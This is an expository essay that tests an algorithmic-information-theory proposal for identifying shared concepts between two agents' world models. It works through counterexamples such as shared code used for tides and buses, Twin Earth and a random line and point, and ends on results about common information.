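# Does the shortest joint description of two agents pick out shared concepts or only shared code?

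## What it means to share part of a shortest description

Agent foundations is a branch of theory that tries to work out mathematically what agents, goals, beliefs and concepts are. An agent here is anything that turns observations into predictions or actions, and its world model is whatever it uses to do this. One open problem is when two agents count as having the same concept. A proposed answer comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs.

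In the proposal's example, two agents look at strawberries and form beliefs about them in the same way. One might then use those beliefs to predict when the berry will rot, while the other uses them to decide whether to eat it. Intuitively, both computations go through a common stage, and that stage is the concept of a strawberry. To find this concept from outside the agents, the proposal takes the shortest program that reproduces both of them. If that program consists of one piece used for both agents and a separate piece for each, the proposal counts the common piece as a shared concept.

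Whether it deserves that name is a harder matter, and it depends on what exactly "shortest" and "common" mean.

### Measuring information by program length

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal machine, a computer that can run any program. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of ten thousand 1s in a row, which a one-line loop can print. The binary digits of π also have a short program, even though they look patternless. Most strings can't be shortened much, because at any given length, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

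Conditional complexity, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. If y is x written backwards, a few instructions are enough, however long x is. If x and y are independent random strings of n bits, K(x|y) is about n because y doesn't help. *Information Distance* (Bennett, Gács and colleagues, 2010) uses this second case.

Joint complexity, K(x,y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs both strings. Outputting a second copy of a string adds very little to this length. Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus* shows that, on one very small universal machine, a program can print any string twice using at most 66 bits more than the string's length.

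The chain rule connects these quantities: K(x,y) ≈ K(x) + K(y|x). A pair can be described by first describing x and then describing y given x. If x takes 1,000 bits and y takes 600 more once x is known, the pair takes about 1,600. The rule has a small error because the shortest program for x carries slightly more information than x does. The program's length is K(x), which no general method can recover from x. Writing K(x) down takes roughly log K(x) bits, or about ten bits when K(x) is 1,000. If the second step starts from the shortest program for x instead of x itself, the rule holds up to a constant. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that the logarithmic term is unavoidable when the second step starts from x itself.

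Mutual information is the number of bits saved by describing two things together rather than separately, K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y). It can be small even when the two things are identical. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, imagine two people who each write down the same 1,000 binary digits. An observer would suspect collusion until learning that the digits are the start of π. A short program can generate those digits, so the two copies share little information, and two people could easily produce them independently. When mutual information is large, Janzing and Schölkopf infer that one thing influenced the other or that a third thing influenced both. For two agents, that third thing might be an object in the world, such as strawberries, or it might be a programming manual.

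All of these numbers depend on the choice of machine, or equivalently of programming language, but only up to a constant. This is the invariance theorem. Putting a Java compiler written in LISP in front of the shortest Java program for x gives a LISP program for x that is longer by the length of the compiler, and the same compiler works for every x. The constant hardly matters for long strings but can matter a great deal for short ones, which is why Grünwald and Vitányi warn that a statement of the form K(a) = b "is not very meaningful". An interpreter that Tromp gives for another minimal language takes 829 bits on a close variant of the same small machine, which gives an idea of the constant's size.

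### The proposal

The definitions so far concern strings, but agents are better thought of as functions from observations to outputs. For a function f, K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f(x) for any input x, to any requested precision. A joint description of two agents f₁ and f₂ is one program that produces both agents' world models, and it is minimal when no shorter program does so. A factorization divides a joint description into parts and specifies which parts each agent uses. A part that both agents use is a shared component.

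This way of dividing up a joint description comes from Janzing and Schölkopf, who wanted to infer causal links between single objects, such as two very similar texts, without statistics. They represent the objects as nodes in a graph, with arrows from causes to effects. Under their algorithmic Markov condition, the joint complexity of the objects is the sum of each object's complexity given the shortest description of its direct causes. Suppose string 1 gives rise to strings 2 and 3, which together give rise to string 4. Then the shortest description of all four consists of string 1, a program that computes string 2 from it, another that computes string 3 from it, and a program that computes string 4 from strings 2 and 3.

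That method starts from strings which somebody has already told apart. A world model doesn't arrive in labelled pieces, and finding the pieces is the job. So the proposal keeps the sum and makes its terms functions instead of observed strings. In the strawberry case there are three of them, A, B and C, with two conditions:

- f₁ = B∘A and f₂ = C∘A, where B∘A means "run A, then hand its output to B";
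- K(f₁,f₂) ≈ K(A) + K(B) + K(C).

The first condition ensures that the pieces reproduce the agents, and the second ensures that splitting the joint description into these pieces adds no length. A is then the shared component, which computes beliefs about strawberries, and B and C are what each agent does with those beliefs. With more agents the graph is larger, but information still flows along the arrows to a final piece for each agent, and the lengths of all the pieces still add up to the joint complexity.

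Suppose each agent alone takes 1,000 bits to describe, and A takes 400 of them, which leaves 600 bits each for B and C. Two separate descriptions take 2,000 bits. A joint description includes A only once, so it takes 400 + 600 + 600 = 1,600 bits. The saving is 400 bits, the length of A. The table compares this factorization with three others that reproduce the same two agents.

| What the common piece contains | Common piece | First agent's piece | Second agent's piece | Total |
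|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| A quarter of A | 100 | 900 | 900 | 1,900 |
| All of A | 400 | 600 | 600 | 1,600 |
| A and also B | 1,000 | about 0 | 600 | 1,600 |

The top two rows fail because they make both agents carry copies of the same material. In the bottom row, the common piece computes the strawberry beliefs and everything the first agent concludes from them, then passes all of this to both agents. The first agent uses the conclusions, while the second ignores them and uses the beliefs. The total is still 1,600 bits, plus a little code to connect the parts, so the formula as it stands allows a "shared" component made up mostly of material that only one agent uses.

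A natural repair is to require that each agent's own route also be as short as possible, so that K(f₁) ≈ K(A) + K(B) and K(f₂) ≈ K(A) + K(C). This assumption is already implicit in the round numbers. It rules out the padded version, which gives the second agent a route of 1,600 bits when 1,000 would be enough. Subtracting the joint length from the combined length of the two routes then leaves K(A), so a shared component must be as long as the mutual information between the agents, up to the usual errors.

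The figures are only for illustration. Tromp's interpreter is 829 bits long, twice the saving here, so a change of machine could outweigh the saving. The proposal makes sense for world models long enough that constants of this size are negligible.

### Why use behaviour alone

The formula deliberately ignores the inside of each agent: K(f) depends on what f does, not on how neurons or circuits do it. The motivation comes from AI. People want an AI system to act on the things they care about, which they think about using concepts like chair and strawberry, but the system plans with its own internal representations. Somebody has to match those concepts to the system's representations to check that a plan is about the right things.

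The proposal is to derive an agent's concepts from its behaviour, rather than match human concepts to parts of the system's workings. The argument is that such a match won't last, because a system that keeps learning may discover new laws of physics, or abstractions no human has thought of, that existing human concepts don't cover.

Picking out an agent's concepts from its behaviour looks hopeless at first, as the author admits. One undivided program is enough to predict what a single agent will do, and may even be the simplest explanation. Behaviour alone gives no reason to separate out a part for strawberries rather than a part for half a strawberry together with half a table. The solution is to add a second agent. Bayesian networks, which chart the dependences among random variables, get their structure from the relations among several variables, and the algorithmic Markov condition gets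 its structure from the relations among several strings. Concepts might likewise get their structure from the relations among several agents, or among several hypotheses inside one agent if the same computation keeps turning up in all of them.

The result can be verified only in a loose sense, although the author describes it as verifiable from the agents' behaviour alone. No program computes K for every string. If one did, a short program could use it to find and print the first string of complexity at least a million bits. That short program would then be a description of the string far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. One can keep looking for shorter programs, but in general one cannot know whether the latest found is the shortest. The problem is worse for a shared component, because mutual information is a difference between complexities, and upper bounds on each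 complexity do not limit the difference in either direction.

The picture and the test also differ in where the common stage is. In the picture, both agents' computations pass through it. The test finds it in the shortest description of what the agents do, and neither agent has to run anything like it. One of them could be an enormous table of stored answers that happens to have a short description.

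### The objection

A piece of a shortest program might not be a concept. It could be a programming trick, a lookup table, or a regularity that turned up in both agents by accident. Demski raises the general worry in *Condensation*, an essay on Sam Eisenstat's rival theory of concepts. The math is only about compression, Demski points out, so the shortest program for some data could just as well be "an incomprehensible mess". Demski thinks many people who like algorithmic information theory instead imagine it as a sort of beautiful scientific theory of the data.

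*Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) describes a tool that finds the shortest machine-code program for a small function by trying every sequence of instructions, shortest first. Massalin applied it to the sign function, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. Massalin reports that most programmers would compare the number with zero and jump to the right answer, which typically takes eight instructions on the Motorola 68020 processor, while clever programmers manage six. The search found a four-instruction program with no comparisons or jumps. It first doubles the number, which moves the sign bit into the processor's carry flag (a one-bit store for overflow from arithmetic). It then subtracts both a second register and the carry from that second register, leaving −1 if the number was negative and 0 otherwise. Next, it negates the doubled number only to set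 the flag if the number isn't zero. Finally, it doubles the second register and adds the carry to get the answer. Massalin calls the logic "really convoluted" and typical of the programs the search finds.

A pair of these instructions, the doubling and the subtraction, appeared again when Massalin searched for the absolute value function, so the two shortest programs have a part in common. Massalin describes this part as extracting the sign of a number, which does sound like a concept. But the second search excluded jumps. With jumps allowed, the ordinary method for absolute value (test the number, skip ahead if it is positive, otherwise negate it) is shorter and doesn't contain the pair. What the two functions share therefore depends on which instructions the machine has. These programs are far too short for the invariance theorem to guarantee anything about them, so they can't show that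 long world models would behave the same way. They do show that Demski's mess is a real possibility, and that a common part can depend as much on the hardware as on the subject matter.

The objection runs together several ways for the proposal to go wrong, and it helps to put three separate questions to any particular case.

Mutual information is the number of bits saved by describing two agents together instead of separately. The saving can be 400 bits even when there is no 400-bit piece that both agents could use.

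Two factorizations may both come to 1,600 bits but differ in what A is. If there are such ties, "the concept the agents share" has no definite meaning until somebody adds a rule for choosing between them.

Program lengths don't show whether both agents use the component to refer to the same thing. Reference is the relation between a concept or word and the thing in the world it is about. A is a procedure for turning inputs into some internal code, and measuring A does not reveal that the code is about strawberries. The agents' agreement must also extend to new instances, such as a strawberry that one agent knows only from a description of its molecules, because a concept that covers only the cases both agents have already met is closer to a list.

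The test can also be too strict on this last question. People had the concept of water before anyone knew that water is H₂O, and on the ordinary view they have the same concept now. But the discovery changed what they predict about water, so a test that looks for the same computation before and after may not find it. The proposal's author accepts the example and expects that a finished theory will need a looser standard of sameness than agreement in predictions.

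## The same code used about different things

Suppose one agent predicts high tides at a harbour from the times of past high tides, and another predicts bus arrivals at a stop from the times of past arrivals. Both begin with the same 400-bit routine, which finds the interval and starting point that best fit a list of times and predicts the next times. The tide agent also has 600 bits of its own about the moon, the shape of the harbour and onshore winds, and the bus agent has 600 bits of its own about rush hours, Sundays and roadworks.

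As in the strawberry example, two separate descriptions take 2,000 bits and a joint one takes 1,600. The routine meets both of the proposal's conditions, and the repair that rules out padding does not exclude it. The formula does not distinguish two agents with beliefs about strawberries from a pair in which one deals with the sea and the other with buses.

A defender can fairly answer that the tide agent and the bus agent do share a concept, that of a regularly repeating event, which people apply to both tides and buses. This answer also fits the essay behind the proposal, *abstraction as a generalization of algorithmic markov*, which sets out to formalize redundant computation across world models. The shared routine is certainly redundant computation. But the essay's purpose is to match an AI system's representations to human concepts, and an engineer who found the routine inside the bus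 agent would learn nothing about whether that agent had any notion of the sea.

The defender has fewer replies to the next case, which drops the routine and gives both agents the same table of 10,000 random bits. One agent reads the table as a chart of 500 stars, with ten bits for each of a star's two coordinates. The other uses it as a cipher key and encrypts a message by flipping every bit that lines up with a 1 in the key. Anyone can recover the whole table without looking inside either agent, by asking the first for all 500 positions or by having the second encrypt 10,000 zeros, which produces the key itself.

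If each agent has another 600 bits of its own, separate descriptions take 21,200 bits and a joint one takes 11,200. The common piece attaches the table to each incoming observation and passes both on. It is 25 times as long as the tide routine, and it is nearly unique. A short program would have to be able to recover any rival common piece from each agent, and the agents have nothing in common beyond the table, so the rival would be the same table in another notation, perhaps written in reverse. There is therefore a shared component and no tie, but one agent uses it to locate stars and the other uses it to hide messages.

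### Could the match be luck?

The objection to the proposal concerns regularities that appear in both agents by accident. Calling the common table "coincidental" could mean that it matches by luck, or that the match is unrelated to what the agents represent. The mathematics rules out the first possibility but not the second.

Levin (2013), in *Forbidden Information*, states that random strings contain k bits of information about a certain sequence, fixed in advance, only with probability 2^−k. In the simplest case, the chance that k coin tosses match the first k bits of a given table is exactly 2^−k. Levin's statement is stronger because the information can take any form. The tosses might match the table backwards, match every third bit, or match only after a long calculation. But each kind of match needs a rule. There are few short rules, and a long rule uses up the bits that the match would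 save.

The statement for two agents is slightly different, because neither agent's string is fixed in advance. It follows from Levin's definitions in a few lines. Let I(x:y) be the mutual information of x and y, and let each string x have weight m(x) = 2^−K(x). If programs mark their own end, these weights add up to at most 1, so they can serve as probabilities. Suppose x and y are drawn independently with these probabilities.

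- Up to a constant factor, 2^I(x:y) equals m(x,y) / (m(x)m(y)).
- To get the average of this ratio, multiply it by m(x)m(y) and add up over all pairs. That leaves the sum of m(x,y), which is again at most 1.
- A positive quantity whose average is at most 1 reaches 2^k with probability at most 2^−k.

So two independent strings share k bits with probability of order 2^−k. This is why Levin (1984), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, treats mutual information as a "deficiency of independence". When it is small, the two strings could have arisen separately. The probability of sharing the tide routine's 400 bits by chance is about one in 10^120, and for the table it is about one in 10^3010. Chance is a plausible explanation only for short pieces. Among a million pairs of unrelated agents, one pair may well share 20 bits.

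The bound holds as stated only when the processes that produce the strings are simple, like coin tossing. If those processes take K(P) and K(Q) bits to describe, the same argument gives only a bound of 2^(K(P)+K(Q)−k). Janzing and Schölkopf construct a case where this matters, in which a long random list specifies which of two biased coins to use for each toss. Two people with copies of the list go through it many times, each tossing separately. Their results are statistically independent, but the list can be recovered from either set, so the two sets share roughly as many bits as the list contains.

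Processing a string x also cannot be expected to raise its information about another string y by more than a small error. Levin proves this for both computations and random processes. He had announced such inequalities for infinite sequences in 1974 without proofs. *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974* (Vereshchagin, 2019) gives the first published proof of the one about random processing.

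### A common source is not a common subject

If luck does not explain a large saving, something in the agents' history must. Hans Reichenbach proposed a similar principle for statistics, that when two variables are statistically dependent, either one causes the other or a third thing causes both. Janzing and Schölkopf apply the same principle to single objects when they infer a common past from large mutual information. *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (2009) illustrates this with two T-shirts from different companies with the same sophisticated pattern. Nobody would believe that the designers came up with it independently.

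The principle follows from the algorithmic Markov condition when the graph has two nodes and no arrow between them. Janzing and Schölkopf derive that condition from a model of causation in which a short program computes each object from its causes and a further input of its own, and they assume that these further inputs share no information with one another. So they partly assume the principle's conclusion, that unexplained matches don't occur, though Levin's bound makes the assumption reasonable. They also don't settle how many shared bits count as significant, which they compare to choosing a cut-off in an ordinary statistical test.

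The star chart and the cipher key might both come from a printed book of random digits that both programmers owned. Or one engineer might have built both machines, an explanation Janzing and Schölkopf offer for two machines that emit the same string. Either way, the saving has a cause, but neither agent is about that cause, just as the star agent doesn't refer to a book of digits.

Two agents may share no concept even when their shared code carries information about the things one of them represents. Suppose the table is a real star catalogue, and a spy service picks it as a key because every embassy library has a copy. Then both agents' tables come from the positions of real stars, and all 10,000 shared bits are information about those positions. The cipher agent still uses them only to scramble messages. Someone who correctly traced the saving in the joint description to the stars would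 wrongly conclude that the cipher agent has beliefs about stars.

The saving is smaller if a simple rule generates the table. A program of perhaps 200 bits can generate the first 10,000 binary digits of the square root of 2, so if the table consists of those digits, the joint description saves about 200 bits instead of 10,000. As with the digits of π, a long common pattern proves little if it was, in Janzing and Schölkopf's words, "too straightforward" to come up with. But the rule has to produce that table in particular, not just a larger collection that contains it. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with Borges's Library of Babel, which holds every possible book of 410 pages. Although a short program can print the whole library, the directions for finding one book in it are as long as the book.

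Under Levin's Independence Postulate, two agents would not contain the same very complex string just because both had picked up the same mathematical fact. The postulate states that a sequence with an n-bit mathematical definition and a sequence that can be located in the physical world with k bits of directions share fewer than about k + n bits. Levin grants that it is unprovable but argues that proven laws support it. If it holds, a big saving from describing two agents jointly always points to history, and a shared piece of pure mathematics contributes only about as many bits as it takes to define.

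The tide routine probably lies somewhere in between. Part of any method for finding a period follows from the task, and two programmers could reach that part separately. Other parts are arbitrary, such as what to do about a missed bus. Ebtekar and colleagues raise the same question about the transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models, and leave open how much of it is historical accident and how much follows from the task of predicting language. They suggest that even Plato might have found it with unlimited computation. In the example, all 400 bits are assumed to be irreducible, so no short statement of the task would generate them, and their likely source is a shared textbook or code library.

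Failing to find a shorter joint description doesn't show that two agents have separate histories. Janzing and Schölkopf give the example of encryption. A message causes its encrypted version, but if cryptographers are right about their best schemes, no efficient test can detect the resemblance without the key.

### Subtracting what everybody knows

The natural remedy is to count only what two agents share beyond some background. Janzing and Schölkopf do this with genomes. The raw mutual information between two unrelated people's DNA is high because both are human. Janzing and Schölkopf therefore give the shortest programs a code h that suits human genomes in general, without counting h toward the programs' length, and ask how many bits the two genomes still share. If any remain, the two people may be more closely related than two humans picked at random.

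Ebtekar and colleagues generalize this background to what they call an information vantage point, which is a universal computer together with a body of data that any program can read without the data counting toward the program's length. How complex something is then depends on what the data contains. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, and a compressed file of it is shorter. One command is enough to fetch the play with an internet connection, and the title is enough for a reader who knows it by heart.

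If the background includes a standard code library, the tide routine shrinks from 400 bits to the length of its index entry, perhaps 15 bits. The tide agent and the bus agent then share almost nothing, which is the right result. The same is true of the random table if the background includes the published book it came from.

We also have to decide what else belongs in the background. Nearly everyone who might build or train an agent has the concept of a strawberry. If the background contains an ordinary encyclopedia, the 400 bits of strawberry beliefs also shrink to an index entry, and two agents that share the concept appear to share almost nothing. Conditioning removes whatever is widely available, including the concepts most worth matching (tree, chair, water), but keeps a random table that only the two agents have.

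One could get the intended answers by putting the code library in the background and leaving strawberries out, but somebody would already have to have sorted concepts from code. Janzing and Schölkopf accept that every discussion of a causal link between two objects needs a specified background, and call causality a relative concept in this sense. Their question still works with a background built in, since we can sensibly ask, "Are these people related, beyond both being human?" But asking "Do these agents share a concept, beyond the things that aren't concepts?" requires the very distinction between concepts and code that the question was supposed to settle.

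### Two kinds of water

The agents in the cases so far differ, but Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment is an argument that even a match in the whole world model doesn't settle reference. Goldstone and Rogosky (2002) summarize the 1973 version in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*. Twin Earth is exactly like Earth except that the stuff people there call water isn't H₂O but another compound, XYZ, which looks, feels and acts the same. A person on Earth and a molecule-for-molecule duplicate on Twin Earth both think that water is wet. (Bodies are mostly water, so the duplicate can't be exact, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Putnam holds that the person on Earth means H₂O and the duplicate means XYZ, even if neither has heard of chemistry.

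Under the proposal, this is the strongest possible match. The duplicates compute the same function, so one description serves for both, and the "shared component" is the entire agent. Observing more behaviour wouldn't distinguish them, because both would react identically to a laboratory reading that indicates XYZ. They differ only in which readings their planets would actually supply, and an agent's function from observations to outputs doesn't include that information.

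Some philosophers would say that the duplicates share a concept in the sense that matters for psychology. Rapaport (2002), in *What Did You Mean by That?*, holds that a first-person point of view is enough to model cognition, and that an external view may help explain how thoughts correspond to the world but adds nothing to the modelling. This position is defensible if the goal is to predict what an agent will say. The proposal can't easily adopt it, because its purpose is practical, and a system sent to Twin Earth to bring back water would fill its tanks with the wrong liquid.

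The converse case, in which agents use different code about the same thing, is more ordinary. One agent knows that water has no strong flavour, relieves thirst and comes out of taps. Another knows it as H₂O, takes readings from laboratory instruments and predicts reactions. If each agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, a joint description might save only 20, even though both know about the same substance. The small saving depends on the second agent having only a modest stock of rules. Program length ignores running time, so if the second agent contained enough physics to work out how water boils and freezes, the first agent's knowledge of boiling and freezing would add few bits to the joint description. Its knowledge about taps would still have to be described separately, because it can't be derived from chemistry alone.

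| Pair of agents | Bits saved | Same referent? |
|---|---|---|
| Tides and buses | 400 | No |
| Star chart and cipher key | 10,000 | No |
| Earth and Twin Earth | A whole agent | No |
| Water by taste and as H₂O | About 20 | Yes |

The figures are invented, but their order counts against even the weaker claim that a longer shared component is better evidence of a shared referent.

### Putting the world into the description

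An obvious reply is that the joint description should include the world as well as the agents. A shared concept would then be a part that both agents have in common with some piece of the world.

Comparing the agents with their surroundings does help with tides and buses, because it shows that they use the common routine for different subjects. The tide agent's own 600 bits overlap with a description of the moon's orbit, and those of the bus agent overlap with a timetable.

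Measuring overlap with the world works less well for the table. If the numbers came from a book of random digits, they share nothing with the sky. Yet the star agent is still talking about stars and getting them wrong, and to call its chart wrong we must already know what it is a chart of. If the numbers came from a real catalogue, both agents' tables share 10,000 bits with the sky, and the cipher key again looks like astronomy. The overlap measures how much accurate information an agent contains about something, whatever the agent uses it for.

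Twin Earth is also a problem for the reply. XYZ has every property of water that the duplicates have noticed, so a duplicate's beliefs overlap with a description of XYZ just as much as with a description of H₂O. To separate them, the description has to say where each duplicate lives and what each one has been drinking. These causal facts seem to be the relevant ones, but a causal history contains many things. Light leaves a strawberry, enters an eye and sets off nerve signals, and each stage carries information about the berry's colour and shape. Something must pick out the berry as the referent rather than the light or the nerve signals, and a shorter program doesn't do this.

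Rapaport makes the same move in the philosophy of mind. Semantics normally relates symbols to the things they stand for. Rapaport takes the union of the symbols and their interpretations, so that the relation holds between two sets of markers inside one system. Applied to people, this makes the interpretations internal stand-ins for external things. When one person warns another about a bee, each has a private representation of the bee, and on Rapaport's first-person view they are trying to communicate about these representations. They correct misunderstandings by negotiation. This may be a good account of conversation, but it concerns how representations come to fit one another. Rapaport adds that if there is an external bee, the listener should beware, but the enlarged description was supposed to provide the link to that bee.

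A theorist who writes down the world model of two agents and a description of their planet can say which part of the text describes the sea, but the reference then comes from the theorist's own words. With this reply, the proposal also loses one of its main attractions, which is that one can find a shared concept from the agents' behaviour alone.

### Letting relations fix the translation

Another reply looks at more of each agent instead of at the world. Perhaps no single piece of code is a concept. Something may be the concept of a mushroom because of its place among other concepts, such as fungus, spore and soup. To find out whether two agents share it, one would then match their whole systems of concepts and see which concepts correspond.

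Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore pressed an old objection to this view, that if a concept's meaning depends on all the others, two people who differ about anything share no concepts. Fodor added that retreating to similar concepts doesn't help, because measuring how similar two people's concepts are requires already knowing which of their beliefs are the same. Goldstone and Rogosky built a computer model called ABSURDIST ("Aligning Between Systems Using Relations Derived Inside Systems for Translation") to show otherwise. Its input is two tables, one for each person, showing how dissimilar each concept is to the others in that person's head. It has no labels, features or sense data. Such a program could match "cat" with "Katze" using subjective ratings of how alike a cat, a dog, a lion, a shark and a tortoise are, and separate ratings for the German words.

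The program keeps a number between 0 and 1 for every possible pairing of a concept in system A with a concept in system B. The numbers start near 0.5, with a little random variation, and change over thousands of rounds. In each round, every other pairing, say of r with y, raises the number for q and x to the extent that the distance from q to r resembles the distance from x to y. The program weights this increase by the current number for r and y. Pairings that match q or x with something else lower the number for q and x. After the last round, any pairing above 0.55 counts as a translation.

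To test their program, Goldstone and Rogosky scattered points at random over a square to make system A, then copied them with a small random displacement to make system B. The correct translation paired each point with its copy. They ran 1,000 trials of 4,000 rounds each for every combination of noise and size. At a noise level of 0.3 per cent, the program recovered the complete translation in under half of the trials with three points, 74 per cent with five points and 92 per cent with fifteen. Larger systems were easier because each point had more relations to identify it. The program also tended to get either all the pairings right or none, because correct pairings reinforce one another.

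The program could pick out a pattern of three points hidden among seven, and it could leave a concept unpaired when the other system had nothing like it. It even separated two points whose lists of distances to their neighbours were identical, by using the distances among the neighbours. This is good evidence against Fodor's claim that similarity requires identity, but weaker evidence about people. Goldstone and Rogosky made system B by copying system A and adding slight noise, so a correct translation was guaranteed to exist. With 0.6 per cent noise, the program translated all fifteen points correctly in only 17 per cent of trials. That is far above chance, which is less than one in a trillion, but two people's views of mushrooms surely differ by more than this noise.

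This approach works better for the taste agent and the chemist. If both also have concepts of ice, steam, rain and salt, and arrange them similarly, their concepts of water could match even though they share hardly any code. It doesn't solve the Twin Earth case. The distances between concepts are the same in both duplicates, so the program would pair the concept of H₂O with the concept of XYZ. Goldstone and Rogosky say that the algorithm finds corresponding concepts but doesn't connect them to the external world.

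Goldstone and Rogosky suggest that relations might supply that connection too, through an extension that would match concepts to physically measurable things. They also cite Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, who argued that if someone renamed every term in an enormous knowledge base G001, G002 and so on, people could still work out what each one meant. Putnam's permutation argument is directed against the idea that relations can connect terms to things in this way.

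Suppose a world has three objects, a harbour, a lighthouse and a bus, and the sentences "The harbour is wet" and "The lighthouse is taller than the bus" are true. We can reinterpret every word by mapping the harbour to the bus, the bus to the lighthouse and the lighthouse to the harbour. "The harbour" now refers to the bus, and "wet" applies to whatever a wet thing was mapped to, which includes the bus, so the first sentence is still true. "The lighthouse" now refers to the harbour, "the bus" refers to the lighthouse, and "taller than" holds between the harbour and the lighthouse, so the second sentence is still true as well. The same method works for any number of objects and sentences and for any such mapping that shuffles the objects. It preserves the truth value of every sentence and every logical relation between sentences, while changing what the words refer to. So the truth of everything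 an agent believes, together with all the relations among its beliefs, cannot determine what the beliefs are about.

The argument doesn't apply to ABSURDIST when it translates between two systems, because the program compares fixed numerical distances and can't reinterpret them. Only a milder, related problem arises there. Four concepts at the corners of a square have eight equally good translations, and the random starting values would determine which one the program picks. The argument does apply when the system is connected to the world, because somebody has to say which relation among real things the distances stand for.

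Choosing the shortest interpretation favours the ordinary one over the shuffled one only in a language that already has short words for harbours and wetness. The shuffled interpretation is longer in that language because it has to specify the reshuffling, which takes about 8,500 bits for an arbitrary reshuffling of 1,000 objects. If the language's basic words follow the shuffle instead, the ordinary interpretation needs the extra 8,500 bits. Nelson Goodman's invented colour word "grue" relies on the same symmetry. Lenat and Feigenbaum's puzzle-solvers would do well for a similar reason, because they would be using their knowledge of the world, and their own words already refer to it.

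Another way out is to say that reference follows causation, so "harbour" can't refer to the bus because buses didn't cause anyone to use the word. Putnam answered that this only adds one more sentence to the theory, and that a shuffle can reinterpret the word "cause" like any other. The usual reply, which seems right, is that causal connections themselves constrain reference, whatever anyone says about them. If so, something outside the web of concepts helps to fix what the concepts are about.

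Goldstone and Rogosky's results suggest that the outside help needn't be large. With fifteen points and 0.6 per cent noise, the program found 31 per cent of the correct pairings unaided. They then gave one correct pairing a head start by setting its initial value to 1. If this had helped only that pairing, the figure could have risen to 35.6 per cent at most, but the actual gain was far larger because support spread from that pairing to the rest. In a further test with ten points, matching points by their relations alone worked better than matching them by the similarity of their positions, and an equal mixture of the two worked best. The head start represented help such as a common label, or a teacher who indicates that two people mean the same object. A program that reproduces both agents might well contain the label, but its length would be the same if the agents used that label for different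 things.

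## A line and a point on it: savings with no shared part

The tide routine and the random table were pieces of code that both agents used, though for different subjects. A saving in the joint description doesn't guarantee that any such shared piece exists. The standard counterexample is a random line and a random point on it.

This example uses a finite field with 2^1000 elements, which is a set of numbers that one can add, subtract, multiply and divide without leaving the set. Naming any element takes at most 1,000 bits. As in school geometry, the equation y = ax + b defines a line, and a point is a pair of numbers. Choose a, b and c at random from the field and let d = ac + b, so the point (c, d) lies on the line. One agent knows the line and, given any x, answers with ax + b. The other knows the point and reports its coordinates.

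The line takes 2,000 bits, for a and b, and the point takes 2,000 bits, for c and d. The two together take only 3,000, because a, b and c determine d. So the mutual information is 1,000 bits. (Nearly all random choices have these lengths, up to the usual logarithmic errors.)

None of the obvious candidates is a 1,000-bit string that both agents have. The second agent can't work out the first agent's slope a, because lines of every slope pass through its point, and the first agent can't work out c, because its line has a point for every value of c. The equation d = ac + b relates what the two agents know, but it takes only a few bits to write down and is the same for every line and point.

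### Why no string holds the shared bits

Suppose there were a 1,000-bit string z that one short program could compute from the line and another from the point. Given z, the line and the point would each take only 1,000 more bits. There are about 2^1000 programs of that length. Running them all on z would produce a list of about 2^1000 candidate lines, including the real one, and a similar list of candidate points. One could then describe the real pair by giving z and the pair's number in a list of all candidate pairs whose point lies on the line.

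There are few such combinations, because two different lines meet in at most one point. Let M be 2^1000, and suppose that each of the M points lies on d of the M lines (a new use of the letter d). About d²/2 pairs of lines then cross at each point, and no pair crosses twice. The M lines form only about M²/2 pairs, so M × d²/2 is at most M²/2, and d is at most √M, or 2^500. This gives at most about 2^1500 combinations, and the limit is lower if some points lie on more lines than others. So 1,500 bits are enough to identify one combination. Together with the 1,000 bits of z, they would describe the line and the point in 2,500 bits, but the joint complexity of the two is 3,000, so z doesn't exist. Shen (2011), in *Kolmogorov complexity as a language*, sketches this argument, and Chernov, Muchnik and colleagues, in *Upper semi-lattice of binary strings*, prove a more general version.

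The argument does not apply to overlapping passages of a random text, which Shen gives as the easiest example of mutual information. Let p, q and r be random strings of 1,000 bits, and let one agent know pq and the other pr. The lengths are again 2,000, 2,000 and 3,000, but this time the agents share the string p. Once p is fixed, every q is compatible with every r, so there are 2^2000 combinations, as many as the joint complexity requires. The three lengths that define mutual information therefore do not determine whether a shared string exists.

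### Two equally short descriptions

The proposal is to find a common piece and two separate pieces whose lengths add up to the joint complexity. The table shows several ways to divide the line and the point.

| Common piece | Its length | Line agent's piece | Point agent's piece | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| The slope | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| A compromise string | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,500 |
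| The whole line | 2,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| The whole point | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Both | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 3,000 |

Chernov and colleagues constructed the compromise string, which carries 1,000 bits about the line and 1,000 about the point, but a joint description that uses it as the common piece is still 500 bits longer than the shortest. The shortest descriptions put at least one whole agent in the common piece. Given the line, the second agent needs only c to find its point, and given the point, the first agent needs only the slope to find its line. Both descriptions take 3,000 bits, and in both the common piece is twice as long as the mutual information.

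No choice of common piece avoids this. For the total to come to 3,000 bits, what remains of one agent once the common piece is removed must carry no information about what remains of the other. Caillat-Grenier, Romashchenko and Zyavgarov (2024), in *Common information in well-mixing graphs and applications to information-theoretic cryptography*, proved a theorem implying that any such piece contains the whole line or the whole point. They distinguish two older ways of turning mutual information into an object. One, due to Péter Gács and János Körner, takes the largest part that can be extracted from both things. The other, due to Aaron Wyner, takes the smallest thing that makes the two independent once it is known. For the line and the point, the first gives about 0 bits and the second gives 2,000, with the mutual information halfway between.

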